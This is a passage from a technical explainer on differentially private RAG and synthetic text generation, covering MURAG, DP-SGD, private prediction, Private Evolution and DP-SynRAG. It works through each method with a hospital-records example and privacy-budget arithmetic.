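The size of the gap itself depends on the records, so the system cannot check it openly. It randomises two steps:

- It chooses how many keywords to release with the exponential mechanism, favouring numbers that are followed by a large gap.
- It adds Gaussian noise to that gap, subtracts a safety margin and releases the keywords only if the result is above 2. The margin is large enough that a gap of 2 or less passes with probability at most δ.

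This method is called propose-test-release. If the test fails, the model answers without any private information. If it passes, the model writes an answer from the question and the keywords. This last step is post-processing, so the length of the answer does not affect the privacy loss.

The test is hard to pass when ε is small. Even if the test used the whole privacy budget, at δ = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 1 the gap would have to be about 37 answers out of 80 for the test to pass half the time. The required gap falls to about 20 at ε = 2 and 7 at ε = 8.

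Tang and colleagues found improvements over the model without retrieval from about ε = 2, but negligible improvement on Natural Questions at ε = 1. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, of 21.67 without retrieval, 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8. A gain of less than one point on 100 questions is weak evidence that the method works at ε = 2. Results also depended on the model. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with keywords than without them, while the 32-billion version nearly matched ordinary RAG at ε = 3.

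These benchmarks suit the method because most of their reference answers are one to four tokens long. But a list of common words does not show how the words are related. If a drug caused a rash in some patients and cured a rash in others, the keywords could be the same for both effects, and the model's answer would be a guess.

### From one answer to a hundred

The next table lists each method's per-answer budget and the basic composition bound for 100 answers. For DPSparseVoteRAG and DP-KSA, the per-answer budget is roughly the lowest at which the method beats a model without retrieval.

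| Method | Cost per answer grows with | Budget per answer | Bound after 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-RAG | Length of the answer | ε ≈ 5, δ = 10⁻³ (reported setting) | ε ≈ 500, δ = 0.1 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG | Number of noisy votes allowed | ε ≈ 10, δ = 10⁻⁴ | ε ≈ 1,000, δ = 0.01 |
| DP-KSA | Neither | ε ≈ 2, δ = 10⁻⁴ | ε ≈ 200, δ = 0.01 |

Even the smallest of these totals gives no meaningful protection. The δ for a single answer from any of these methods also exceeds the recommended limit of 1/n, which is 0.0000025 for the hospital's 400,000 records.

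### MURAG: a budget for each document

When a patient asks about asthma, records of knee operations don't affect the answer, but basic composition still counts a privacy loss for them. In *Private-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid counting this loss with a method called MURAG, which they presented at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. MURAG builds on the individual privacy filters of Feldman and Zrnic (2021), which track each record's loss separately.

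Let ε_q be the cost of one answer and M the number of questions for which the system may use any one document. Every document starts with a budget of Mε_q. For each question, MURAG does the following:

1. It ignores the documents that have less than ε_q left.
2. From the rest, it selects every document whose relevance score is above a fixed threshold τ, and deducts ε_q from the budget of each.
3. It passes the k most relevant of these to a variant of DPSparseVoteRAG, which writes an answer that satisfies DP with budget ε_q and δ = 0.

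The total privacy loss is then at most Mε_q, however many questions are asked. Suppose a second database matches the source database except that it lacks John Smith's record, and that both have produced the same answers so far. Every other document has the same budget left in both cases, because deductions depend only on a document's own scores. If Smith's record is below the threshold for the next question, or has run out of budget, the system behaves identically with and without it. If the record is above the threshold and has budget left, the probability of any given answer changes by a factor of at most e^(ε_q). This can happen at most M times, so the probability of the whole series of answers changes by a factor of at most e^(Mε_q).

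MURAG deducts ε_q from the budget of every document above the threshold, including those that the model never reads because they are not among the top k. The proof depends on this apparently wasteful step. If MURAG deducted only from the top k, Smith's record could push another record out of that group and preserve its budget. From then on, the two databases would differ in more than one document, and the proof would fail.

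The hospital also has to keep the remaining budgets secret. They depend on which records exist, so a message that a certain record's budget has run out would reveal that the record is in the database.

### An adaptive threshold

A fixed threshold works badly when scores vary between questions. A threshold low enough to select k documents for a question with few close matches may select thousands for another question. At M = 1, one question about asthma could use up every asthma record in the hospital, even though the model reads only 50 of them.

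The second version, MURAG-ADA, chooses a threshold for each question. It divides the relevance scores into narrow bins (in the experiments, 0.2 wide and between 70 and 100) and starts with the highest-scoring bin. In each bin it counts the documents that still have budget, with Laplace noise, and adds the noisy count to a running total. When the total reaches k, it stops and uses the lower edge of that bin as the threshold. The counting uses part of ε_q, and writing the answer uses the rest.

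Each document falls into only one bin, so the counting uses that document's privacy budget at most once per question. Documents in bins that the search never reaches use none of their budget. Releasing a noisy version of the k-th highest score would be simpler, but Wu and colleagues point out that it would use some of every document's budget on every question.

On TriviaQA, using ε = 1 for the counting gave a threshold error of at most about 0.2 and left most of an ε_q of 10 for the answer.

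### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments with M = 1, so the system could use each document for only one question and the total budget equaled ε_q. They used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with about 20 million Wikipedia documents as the source database. At a total ε of 10, both versions of MURAG beat the model without retrieval in most cases. When Wu and colleagues instead applied DPSparseVoteRAG to each question separately and added up the privacy losses, they needed a total ε of more than 1,000 for comparable accuracy. *Beyond Per-Question Privacy*, an earlier workshop paper by Wu, Wang and Wang, reports the same contrast.

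The hundredfold saving follows almost directly from the choice of questions, because most documents were among the top 50 for only one or two of the 100 questions.

Random sampling did not achieve a similar reduction in privacy loss. By drawing a random tenth of the database before each question, the system could use ε ≈ 0.71 per answer within the same total. But if a question had 50 relevant documents, only about five would be in the sample, and accuracy stayed below that of the model without retrieval.

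Wu and colleagues also tested 400 questions from the MQuAKE dataset, grouped in chains about the same people, places or things. The questions in a chain need many of the same documents, and at M = 1 the first question uses them up. The table gives retrieval precision, the share of retrieved documents that were among the 50 most relevant.

| Questions | Fixed threshold (MURAG) | Private adaptive threshold (MURAG-ADA) | Exact adaptive threshold, without privacy |
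|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78.8% | 92.6% | 99.4% |
| TriviaQA | 72.2% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| MQuAKE (linked) | 17.6% | 40.7% | 43.5% |

On the linked questions, the adaptive threshold more than doubled precision and gave clearly better answers. But even an exact threshold would have reached only 43.5 per cent precision, so little of the shortfall comes from noise in the threshold. Most must come from documents that earlier questions had used up. On the unlinked questions, plain MURAG gave better answers despite its lower precision, because it could use the whole budget to write them.

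With M = 5, precision rose substantially, but the total budget was five times ε_q. If the total stayed at 10, each answer would get ε = 2, well below the level at which DPSparseVoteRAG usually starts to help.

On a medical database of about 200,000 doctor–patient dialogues, MURAG beat the model without retrieval at ε = 10. Wu and colleagues also attacked the system, asking 30 questions about each target document to find out whether it was in the database. The attack's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, fell from about 0.6 without protection to about 0.5 with it. This is expected at M = 1, since at most one of the 30 questions can use the target document. Under the same limit, anyone can take a record out of use for all later patients by asking one well-aimed question.

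### How quickly documents run out

MURAG never stops answering, but it has fewer and fewer documents to work with. Zhang, who is also a co-author of the MURAG paper, calculates how fast they disappear in a simple model where each question independently has probability p of selecting a given document. With M = 1, the document is available for question t only if none of the t − 1 earlier questions selected it. The probability of this is

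(1 − p)^(t−1).

When M = 1, the probability that a document is still available falls to one half after ln 2/(−ln(1 − p)) questions, where p is the fraction of questions that select it. This half-life is about 69 questions (0.693/0.01005) for a document that 1 per cent of questions select, and about 2.4 (0.693/0.288) for one that 25 per cent select. With a larger M, the document remains available until its M-th selection.

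| Share of questions that select the document | Half-life at M = 1 | Chance it is available after 100 questions at M = 1 | Half-life at M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 questions | 90% | about 4,700 questions |
| 1% | 69 questions | 37% | about 470 questions |
| 25% | 2.4 questions | practically zero | about 18 questions |

The documents that patients need most often therefore become unavailable first. If a quarter of the questions to a lung clinic concern asthma and the threshold is loose, the asthma records will become unavailable within the first few questions.

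Real questions are not independent, and a series that draws evenly on the database would do better than this model predicts. But if each answer uses 50 documents and M = 1, the hospital's 400,000 documents can supply at most 8,000 answers, even if no two questions need the same document. The limit within a single topic is much lower, because 5,000 asthma records would be enough for only 100 questions about asthma. The assistant was supposed to answer thousands of questions, so it could plausibly reach either limit.

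Losing documents doesn't always make answers worse, because similar records may still be available or the model may already know the answer. But an average over 100 questions can hide a decline, since it combines early answers, written when most documents were available, with later ones. Zhang recommends plotting accuracy against a question's position in the series, which would show any decline directly and requires no extra experiments.

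### Reusing earlier answers

Wu and colleagues discuss the extreme case in which someone keeps asking the same question. The first answer may be good, but it uses up the relevant documents, so later answers get worse. They suggest storing the earlier answers and retrieving them as additional documents, which causes no further privacy loss because it is post-processing.

Reusing stored answers would help most with the popular questions that use up documents' privacy budgets fastest. If 50 patients ask what their wheezing might mean, the system can use the real records to answer the first patient and give the stored answer to the other 49.

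Reusing stored answers has drawbacks, though. Each answer contains random errors, and reuse would repeat them to everyone who asks later. A stored answer also covers little beyond the question that produced it. If the first patient asked only about the likely diagnosis, the stored text may not mention treatment, and the records that could have supplied it are no longer available. The privacy guarantee also covers the source database but not the people who ask. A patient's description of her own symptoms could end up in the stored text and reach other users, so the hospital would have to protect the questions separately.

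As the real records run out, stored answers make up a growing share of what the system can retrieve. The hospital is, in effect, gradually building a synthetic database whose contents depend on what people asked first. It could also build one deliberately by putting a few thousand likely questions to MURAG before opening the service, storing the answers and disconnecting the source database. This one-time release would have a total privacy loss of at most Mε_q and could then serve any number of patients, but only on subjects the hospital had thought to ask about.

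## Three ways to generate private synthetic text

General-purpose generators don't need a list of questions, because they write new texts that resemble the patient records as a whole. The three main kinds each start from an ordinary way of producing text with a language model. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the designer finds the repeated step that takes information from the records and makes that step private. The step is computing the gradient in fine-tuning, choosing each token in private prediction, and selecting finished texts in Private Evolution.

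### Rewriting without a guarantee

An alternative is to have a model rewrite each record. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a careful version called SAGE. It extracts the key attributes of the original data and generates new text from them, which AI agents then revise repeatedly to make it more private. The paper reports answers about as good as those from the original data, with much lower privacy risk.

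However, they do not claim a formal bound, and record-by-record rewriting cannot easily have one. If a synthetic text is a rewrite of John Smith's record, it would almost certainly not exist without that record, so the likelihood ratio has no useful cap.

Synthetic text made without DP can reveal whose records were in the source. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tested generators with and without DP. Without DP, an attacker who saw only the synthetic text could identify 39 to 52 per cent of the atypical records in the source, with a false-positive rate below 5 per cent. With DP, the best attacks found at most about 18 per cent.

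### Fine-tuning with DP-SGD

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on the hospital's records until it can write similar ones. Training relies on gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how to adjust the model's parameters to make a given text more probable. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits what each record contributes:

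1. It draws a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each one.
2. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a fixed length C to exactly C.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divides by the batch size.
4. It updates the model with the result and starts again with a new batch.

Adding or removing one record changes the sum in step 3 by at most C, so each update is a Gaussian mechanism. The privacy losses from these updates add up over the training run, and drawing batches at random reduces the total.

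Training takes the whole source database as input and produces model weights that satisfy DP. Sampling text from the model is post-processing, so generating a million texts causes no more privacy loss than generating ten. To control what the model writes about, developers put a short label in front of each training text, such as the product type and score of a review. After training, they supply the same labels and the model writes the rest. A hospital could use the type of document as its label.

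Ponomareva and colleagues consider this the best method when there are plenty of records and computing power. It also works well on records unlike anything in the model's original training data. They advise against it for fewer than about 5,000 records or for ε below 1. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) examined the length, vocabulary and grammar of the generated texts and found that the noise harms the writing.

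The hospital needs access to the model's weights, so it can't use models that companies offer only through an API. It also needs a lot of computing power, because calculating a gradient for every record is slow and uses a lot of memory. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2-Large, a small model by current standards, on 1.9 million Yelp reviews took 1,764 GPU hours. Generating 100,000 reviews from it then took 7 hours. Training only a small set of added parameters reduces the work and also tends to improve the text under DP.

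### Private prediction

Private prediction puts real records into prompts and makes the choice of each token private, without changing the model's weights. DP-RAG works in much the same way, but private prediction runs before anyone asks a question. Earlier private prediction methods could generate fewer than ten texts at a reasonable ε. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) raised this to thousands.

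Their algorithm first divides the records into batches of about s, with each record in exactly one batch. It then does the following for each batch:

1. It gives the model s separate prompts, each containing one record and a request for similar text.
2. For each prompt, the model scores every possible next token. The algorithm shifts the scores so that the highest equals c, and raises any that are below −c to −c.
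3. It averages the s sets of scores and draws one token by softmax at temperature τ.
4. It adds that token to all s prompts and repeats.

One record contributes at most c/s to the average, so drawing each token is an exponential mechanism with ρ = ½(c/(sτ))². Amin and colleagues got good text with s = 250, c = 10 and τ = 2, which gives ρ = 0.0002 per token. At δ = 10⁻⁶, a budget of ε = 10 allows about 6,800 tokens per batch, or 34 texts of 200 tokens, while ε = 1 allows 87 tokens, less than half a text.

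The privacy loss for the whole database is no greater than for a single batch, because John Smith's record is in only one batch and removing it changes only that batch's texts. This rule, called parallel composition, requires that a record's batch depend only on the record itself, which the hospital can arrange by assigning batches with a hash function.

The hospital's 400,000 records would make 1,600 batches, enough for about 54,000 texts at ε = 10. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes a temperature of 2, which makes the writing rather random, and a lower temperature would use more of the privacy budget for every token. Ponomareva and colleagues' rule of thumb is 25 texts of 200 tokens per 1,000 records, or 10,000 texts for the hospital.

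Amin and colleagues' method can also save privacy budget with the sparse vector technique, as DPSparseVoteRAG does. The technique works best for rigidly formatted text. For structured movie records generated at ε = 1, it increased the output from 94 records to 893 and the share with valid formatting from 81 to 96 per cent.

### InvisibleInk

Most of a token's score reflects grammar and general knowledge, which the model has without seeing any patient records. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) therefore clips only the difference between the scores with and without a record. On hospital discharge summaries, these differences spanned about a tenth of the range of the full scores, so a clipping limit C of about 1 distorted them no more than a limit of 8 distorted the full scores.

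A text of T tokens generated from B records has

ρ = TC²/(2B²τ²).

Cutting C to an eighth allows the batch size B to be an eighth as large for the same privacy. The model processes every record in the batch for each token, so computation also falls by a factor of about eight. InvisibleInk generates one text per batch, so N records give at most N/B texts.

InvisibleInk also avoids drawing very unlikely tokens, a common cause of incoherent text. Ordinary top-k sampling draws only from the k highest-scoring tokens, but choosing this list from the private scores would leak information. Choosing it from the public scores could exclude words common in hospitals but rare elsewhere. InvisibleInk starts with the public list and adds every token whose public score is within 2C/B of the cut-off. This usually added about ten tokens.

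If the budget is very small, C is close to zero and the model writes as if it had seen no records. The text is still fluent, so readers may not notice how little it draws on the records. Vinod and colleagues evaluated the generated text with MAUVE, which scores how closely the overall distribution of generated texts matches that of real ones. On the discharge summaries, a model with no access to the records scored 68.6 per cent. With 7 records per batch, InvisibleInk scored 72.0 per cent at ε = 10 but 66.9 per cent at ε = 1, so the patient records made no measurable improvement at ε = 1.

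### Private Evolution

In Private Evolution, the model that writes the texts never sees the records. Lin and colleagues developed the method for images, and Xie and colleagues adapted it to text as Aug-PE:

1. The model writes a set of candidate texts from prompts that contain no private data, such as a request for a clinic note about breathing problems.
2. An embedding model turns the candidates and the real records into vectors. Each record counts as one vote for the candidate closest to it.
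3. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise to every candidate's vote count and keeps the N candidates with the highest totals.
4. The model writes variations of these by paraphrasing them or by filling in blanked-out words. The old texts and their variations are the candidates for the next round.

The output is the N texts selected in the last round. One record changes one count by 1, so T rounds have ρ = T/(2σ²), however long the texts are. Ten rounds at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ require σ of about 17, so a candidate with five votes is almost indistinguishable from one with none. At ε = 10, σ is about 1.9. Generating more candidates uses no extra privacy budget but leaves fewer votes for each. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore consider the method suitable only for synthetic databases no larger than the source.

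With this method, the hospital can use any model that returns text, including the strongest commercial ones. The method also takes much less computation than fine-tuning. With GPT-2-Large, Xie and colleagues generated 100,000 Yelp reviews in 27 or 139 GPU hours, depending on the number of variations per text.

The drawback is that the model's training must already have covered the subject. For abstracts of medical papers, Aug-PE with GPT-2 models did worse than fine-tuning the same models. It did better with GPT-3.5, but the private data contributed little. Xie and colleagues trained a small model on the synthetic abstracts and tested how often it predicted the next word of real ones. Its accuracy rose only from 29.7 per cent with GPT-3.5's first attempts, before any voting, to 30.4 per cent after all the rounds, even with no noise in the votes. Voting helped more with reviews of machine-learning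 papers, where accuracy at identifying a paper's research area rose from 34.4 to 45.4 per cent.

### Comparing the three methods

The table draws mainly on Ponomareva and colleagues' comparison.

| | DP-SGD fine-tuning | Private prediction | Private Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the private step releases | Model weights | Each token of the text | Noisy vote counts, which select the texts |
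| Amount of text for a fixed budget | Unlimited | About 25 short texts per 1,000 records at ε = 10 | In practice, no more texts than source records |
| Model access needed | Weights | Scores for every token | Text output only |
| Time to first text | Long | Short | Medium |
| Work needed for new records | Train again on the whole database | Run the new batches | Repeat the voting |

The hospital has 400,000 records and its own hardware, so fine-tuning would probably suit it best. A clinic with 800 records could hardly use fine-tuning, and Ponomareva and colleagues recommend Private Evolution for collections that small.

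The case for private prediction is less settled. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend it only for quick prototypes and short texts. In *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference*, Bie and Syed (2025) found that private prediction did better than fine-tuning when both used a set of about 1,000 news articles. GPT-3 classified 80.1 per cent of articles correctly when its prompt contained examples from private prediction, and 68.1 per cent when the examples came from a fine-tuned model. Private prediction is also convenient when records arrive continuously, because new patients' records can form new batches without affecting the privacy of earlier patients.

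### Generators from 2026

Several newer generators are designed to produce unlimited text, as fine-tuning does, without its drawbacks. *EPSVec* (2026) condenses the source database into a "dataset vector", which shifts a model's internal activations so that its writing resembles the source. The method adds noise to this vector once and can then use it to generate any number of texts. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) protects the records' embeddings and uses them to steer a diffusion language model, which writes by repeatedly refining a whole passage. On two datasets, its texts matched the real data more closely than those from Private Evolution or DP-SGD fine-tuning. *DP-RFT* (2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning, with noisy votes from the private records as the reward.

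*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gets much more text from private prediction by replacing DP with PAC privacy, which limits how much an attack can improve on the attacker's prior chance of success. After a million tokens, its bound on a membership test's success rate was 51.08 per cent, which is close to guessing. Unlike DP, PAC privacy does not give a worst-case guarantee, and its bound does not translate into an ε.

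### Why the texts come out average

All three main methods use the records only through totals or averages to which each record contributes very little. Suppose that, in private prediction with Amin and colleagues' settings, some of the 250 records in a batch give a drug name the highest possible score and the rest give it the lowest. If one record gives it the highest score, the drug name is 1.04 times as likely to be chosen as a token that every record scores lowest. If 100 records do, it is 55 times as likely.

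Random batches make this worse. If 4,000 of the hospital's 400,000 records mention a reaction to the drug, a typical batch contains two or three of them, and they raise the odds of the relevant word by only about 10 per cent. The synthetic texts may therefore hardly ever mention the reaction, even though thousands of patients have had it.

Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, address this by putting similar records in the same batch. Private clustering algorithms worked poorly on text embeddings, so the researchers took the cluster centres from a public dataset based on Wikipedia and used a little of the budget (ε ≈ 0.1) to find which centres had enough records. In a test on Yelp reviews without any privacy protection, clustering raised MAUVE from 0.46 to 0.65, compared with 0.87 for real reviews. With their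 private clustering and a total ε of 10, MAUVE rose only from 0.415 to 0.449, though the gain was larger on news articles.

When the records in a batch are similar, removing one hardly changes their median score for a token. Replacing the average with the median therefore reduced the reported ε from about 10 to between 2.3 and 5.1, with similar quality. But this ε depends on the actual records and the generated text, so the hospital would know it only after generating the text, which makes the guarantee weaker than standard DP.

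In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) prove that Private Evolution's usual ways of selecting candidates can miss a constant fraction of the clusters of records, even when the clusters are clearly separated. Their version, GAPE, provably covers every cluster above a certain size, provided that the model can write suitable variations. For 400,000 records at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that minimum size is about 2,400 records, ignoring constants. Smaller clusters may also be covered, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

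In DP-SGD, a detail found in only one record can shift the summed gradient by at most C, while the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of σC. The model therefore learns mainly what many records have in common. It can learn what an asthma record usually looks like but still replace an unusual dose with a typical one.

Common tests of synthetic text can miss this loss because a classifier can learn to recognise restaurant reviews from a few typical words. Vinod and colleagues found that a classifier trained on fragments averaging no more than 30 tokens could choose among ten business categories with 56 per cent accuracy. To keep specific facts, generators built for retrieval gather records on the same subject before writing.

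## Building a synthetic database for retrieval

DP-SynRAG (Mori et al., Findings of ACL 2026) adds a clustering stage to private prediction. Amin and colleagues generate text from batches of largely unrelated records, so averaging an asthma case with a knee operation obscures the details of both. DP-SynRAG first clusters records by subject, then generates one synthetic text per cluster. If 80 records in a cluster name the same disease, averaging preserves the disease but removes details that differ between patients, such as their names.

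Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues also grouped similar records, but they took their cluster centres from Wikipedia. Mori and colleagues consider public centres unrealistic for a private database. They find the subjects in the records themselves, which uses some of the privacy budget.

The main test database, Medical Synth, contains 8,000 doctor responses on 100 invented diseases, an average of about 80 per disease. Because the diseases are invented, a language model cannot name them without retrieval. Accuracy is the share of 1,000 patient questions for which the assistant's answer contains the right disease.

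The method has five steps.

| Step | What it reads | What it releases | Privacy cost (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword histogram | Every document | A noisy count for each word in a public vocabulary | K/(2σ_h²), once |
| Clustering | Every document and the released keywords | Nothing | None of its own |
| Removing outliers | The embeddings of a cluster's documents | A noisy mean and a similarity threshold | ε_θ²/8 + 1/(2σ_μ²) per cluster |
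| Rephrasing | The remaining documents in the cluster | One text of T tokens | (T/2)(c/τ)² per cluster |
| Self-filtering | The synthetic texts | The texts worth keeping | None |

### Counting keywords

A language model reads each document separately and picks the K single words that best capture its specific content. From John Smith's record it might pick "wheezing", "breathing" and "asthma", among others. The system counts how many documents produced each word and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_h to every count.

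Limiting each document to K words keeps the noise small. One document changes K counts by 1 each, so the list of counts has a sensitivity of √K in straight-line distance. Mori and colleagues used K = 10 and gave this step ρ = 0.1, which makes σ_h about 7. With noise of that size, a word shared by 80 documents stands out clearly, but one shared by five does not. Counting every distinct word in a document, say 60 of them, would require about two and a half times as much noise.

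The system must also add noise to the counts of words that no document produced. Otherwise, a word's presence in the histogram would show that some record contained it. The vocabulary therefore cannot depend on the records. Mori and colleagues used the English word list from NLTK, a language-processing library, with common words such as "the" removed. Invented disease names are not on that list, so the Medical Synth clusters have to form around symptoms and other ordinary words. A hospital would have the same problem with new drugs and rare syndromes unless it used a public medical vocabulary.

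The R words with the highest noisy counts become the keywords. Mori and colleagues set R at the point where the counts have fallen to about 3σ_h, or 21, to keep out words whose true count is zero. But the NLTK list has roughly 236,000 words, and about one in 740 will exceed 3σ_h by chance, so as many as 300 of the 500 keywords for Medical Synth could be accidental. An accidental keyword takes a place that a real one could have had, but it does little other harm, because few documents contain it and the filter in the last step will usually discard the resulting text.

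### Assigning documents to clusters

Each keyword defines a cluster, which can include any document containing that keyword. A document can belong to at most L clusters, with L set to 5 in the main experiments. The system goes through the keywords from the rarest to the most common and stops assigning a document once it is in L clusters.

Suppose the keywords are "symptoms", "breathing", "asthma", "wheezing" and "pollen", from most to least common, and L is 2. John Smith's record contains all of them except "pollen", so it joins the clusters for "wheezing" and "asthma". If the system started with the most common words, his record would join the clusters for "symptoms" and "breathing", alongside records about heart failure and panic attacks.

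This step uses none of the privacy budget because the system never releases the membership lists. The privacy proof still relies on the assignment rule, under which John Smith's clusters depend only on his own record once the keywords are fixed. A rule that closed each cluster after 100 documents would invalidate the proof, because removing his record could let another document into the cluster.

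Matching by words works badly when records describe the same thing differently. For example, a record that mentions a "whistling breath" will not join the "wheezing" cluster. Mori and colleagues suggest adding synonyms or having a language model assign more abstract topics. Otherwise, a fact may never have enough records in one cluster to appear in any text. As Zhang points out, information that the synthetic database fails to preserve is unavailable for every later question.

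### Removing outliers

Documents that share a word may not share a subject. A cluster for "cold", for example, could mix records of patients who have a runny nose with records of patients who have poor circulation in their hands. The system therefore looks for the cluster's main subject and drops the documents furthest from it.

It scales each document's embedding to length 1, adds up the embeddings in the cluster and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_μ to every coordinate. Mori and colleagues call the result a mean embedding, although they do not divide by the number of documents. The comparison uses only the embedding's direction, which division would not change, and an empty cluster would require dividing by zero.

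The system then keeps roughly the k documents closest to that direction. Keeping exactly k would increase the privacy loss, because removing one document would let in the next. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) describes a method for private answers based on top-k retrieval, which has to account for this swap. The swap doubles the largest change that one document can cause and, in zCDP, quadruples the privacy loss from each token.

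DP-SynRAG avoids the swap by reusing DP-RAG's private threshold, which Grislain set out in *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024). In the exponential mechanism that draws it, the utility of a threshold θ is

u(θ) = −|number of documents with similarity above θ − k|.

The noisy mean is much more reliable for large clusters. Mori and colleagues report a privacy budget of ρ = 0.009 per cluster for this whole step. Even if the entire budget went to the mean, σ_μ would be about 7.5. Suppose a stray document's similarity to each on-topic document is 0.3 lower than their similarity to one another. With 80 on-topic documents, the stray's total similarity is about 24 lower than theirs, well beyond the noise. With 15, the gap is only 4.5, and the system can easily keep the stray and drop a relevant document.

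### Writing one text per cluster

The system prompts the language model separately for each remaining document, asking it to rephrase the text without altering the important information. As Amin and colleagues do, it then draws each token by softmax at temperature τ from scores limited to between −c and c. It sums these scores over the cluster instead of averaging them.

The rule for limiting the scores also differs. Amin and colleagues clip the scores themselves, which are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, to between −10 and 10. A token that is 1 per cent as probable as the most probable token has a score that is lower by only about a quarter of that range.

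DP-SynRAG uses Grislain's rule, which divides each token's probability by that of the most probable token, then shifts and scales the results to fit between −c and c. The most probable token gets c, a token half as probable gets about 0, and a token 1 per cent as probable gets almost −c. Nearly all of each document's small influence therefore goes to separating the most probable token from plausible alternatives.

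The method produces one text per cluster, so R limits the size of the synthetic database. Medical Synth's 8,000 documents became at most 500 texts of 70 tokens each. Writing a second text from every cluster would use as much privacy budget as writing the first.

### Filtering the texts

The last step reads only the synthetic texts, so it is post-processing. The language model answers a yes-or-no question about each text, and the system keeps the texts that get a yes. For Medical Synth, the question was whether the text names a specific diagnosis. For Movielens, a database of people's favourite films, the question was whether the text names a film from the twentieth century.

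The filter is meant to remove gibberish, which small clusters often produce. It runs before anyone asks a question, so it doesn't slow down the answers. But the designer has to know what people will ask about. Mori and colleagues did not filter the texts for SearchQA, a set of quiz questions on many subjects, because it has no fixed task. A hospital assistant may be closer to SearchQA than to Medical Synth, since a filter that keeps only texts with a diagnosis could discard useful information about diet or side effects.

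### The privacy theorem

Mori and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers all five steps. For any δ above zero, DP-SynRAG satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), where

ρ = K/(2σ_h²) + L · [ε_θ²/8 + 1/(2σ_μ²) + (T/2)(c/τ)²].

The term before the bracket is the privacy loss from the histogram. The bracket contains the privacy loss for a single cluster, which comes from the threshold, the noisy mean and the T tokens.

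One document changes a token's total score by at most c, so drawing the token from a softmax at temperature τ is an exponential mechanism with ε = 2c/τ. *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (Cesar and Rogers, 2020) bounds the privacy loss of an exponential mechanism by ε²/8, which is ½(c/τ)² per token. Under the older bound, the same privacy budget would allow each document only half as much influence.

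The number of clusters, R, does not appear in the formula because one record can affect the text of at most L clusters. If the hospital's database and a copy without John Smith's record produce the same noisy histogram, only the clusters containing his record can differ. The bracket limits the privacy loss from each of those clusters. The other clusters, at least 495 of them when R = 500 and L = 5, contain the same documents in both databases, so their text has the same probabilities and causes no privacy loss. The Rényi divergences of the separate clusters add up, so the total is at most L times the bound for one cluster.

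This extends parallel composition to groups that overlap. *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (Smith, Asghar and colleagues, 2021) showed that the best use of parallel composition depends on the "maximum overlap", the largest number of queries that cover the same possible record. It also proved that finding this number is NP-hard as the number of queries grows. DP-SynRAG does not need to find it, because the clustering rule caps the overlap at L.

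Extra clusters use no additional privacy budget, but each cluster then holds fewer documents on average. With 8,000 documents, L = 5 and R = 500, the average cluster has at most 80 documents. For the hospital's 400,000 records, the same average would allow 25,000 clusters if there were enough useful keywords.

### The budget at ε = 10

Mori and colleagues' main experiments used ε = 10 and δ = 0.001. Solving the conversion formula for ρ gives

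ρ = (√(ε + ln(1/δ)) − √(ln(1/δ)))² ≈ 2.20.

The histogram uses 0.1 of the privacy budget, which leaves 2.10. Dividing that by L = 5 gives 0.42 per cluster, and subtracting the reported 0.009 for removing outliers leaves about 0.41 for the 70 tokens. Setting 35(c/τ)² equal to 0.41 gives c/τ ≈ 0.108. At the temperature of 1 that Mori and colleagues used, one document can therefore raise or lower a token's score by at most about 0.11.

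One published setting does not fit this calculation. Mori and colleagues list ε_θ = 0.4 for the threshold, which alone gives ρ = 0.4²/8 = 0.02, more than twice the 0.009 they report for the threshold and the noisy mean together. If the combined ρ is actually 0.029, c only has to fall from 0.108 to 0.106 to keep the total at ε = 10. If they instead ran the system with the higher ρ and the original c, the true ε was about 10.3.

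An influence of 0.11 per document is enough only when many documents agree. Suppose every document in a cluster strongly favours the same next token. Each document adds 0.11 to that token's score and subtracts 0.11 from nearly all the others, which multiplies the favoured token's odds against any one of them by about 1.24. The combined factor is about 34 million with 80 documents but only 76 with 20, which is too small to outweigh the roughly 128,000 tokens that a model such as Llama 3.1 can choose from. According to the formula, the favoured token would be chosen in more than 99 per cent of draws with 80 documents, 78 per cent with 60 and 4 per cent with 40.

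The actual decline seems gentler. When Mori and colleagues reduced the target cluster size k from 80 to 40, accuracy on Medical Synth fell from 67.3 to 57.8 per cent, though under the formula most of the texts should have become unreadable. This may be because they built their system on Grislain's code. Grislain's method also counts the scores the model gives without any private document, which favours fluent text without using any of the privacy budget. The published formula for DP-SynRAG has no such term.

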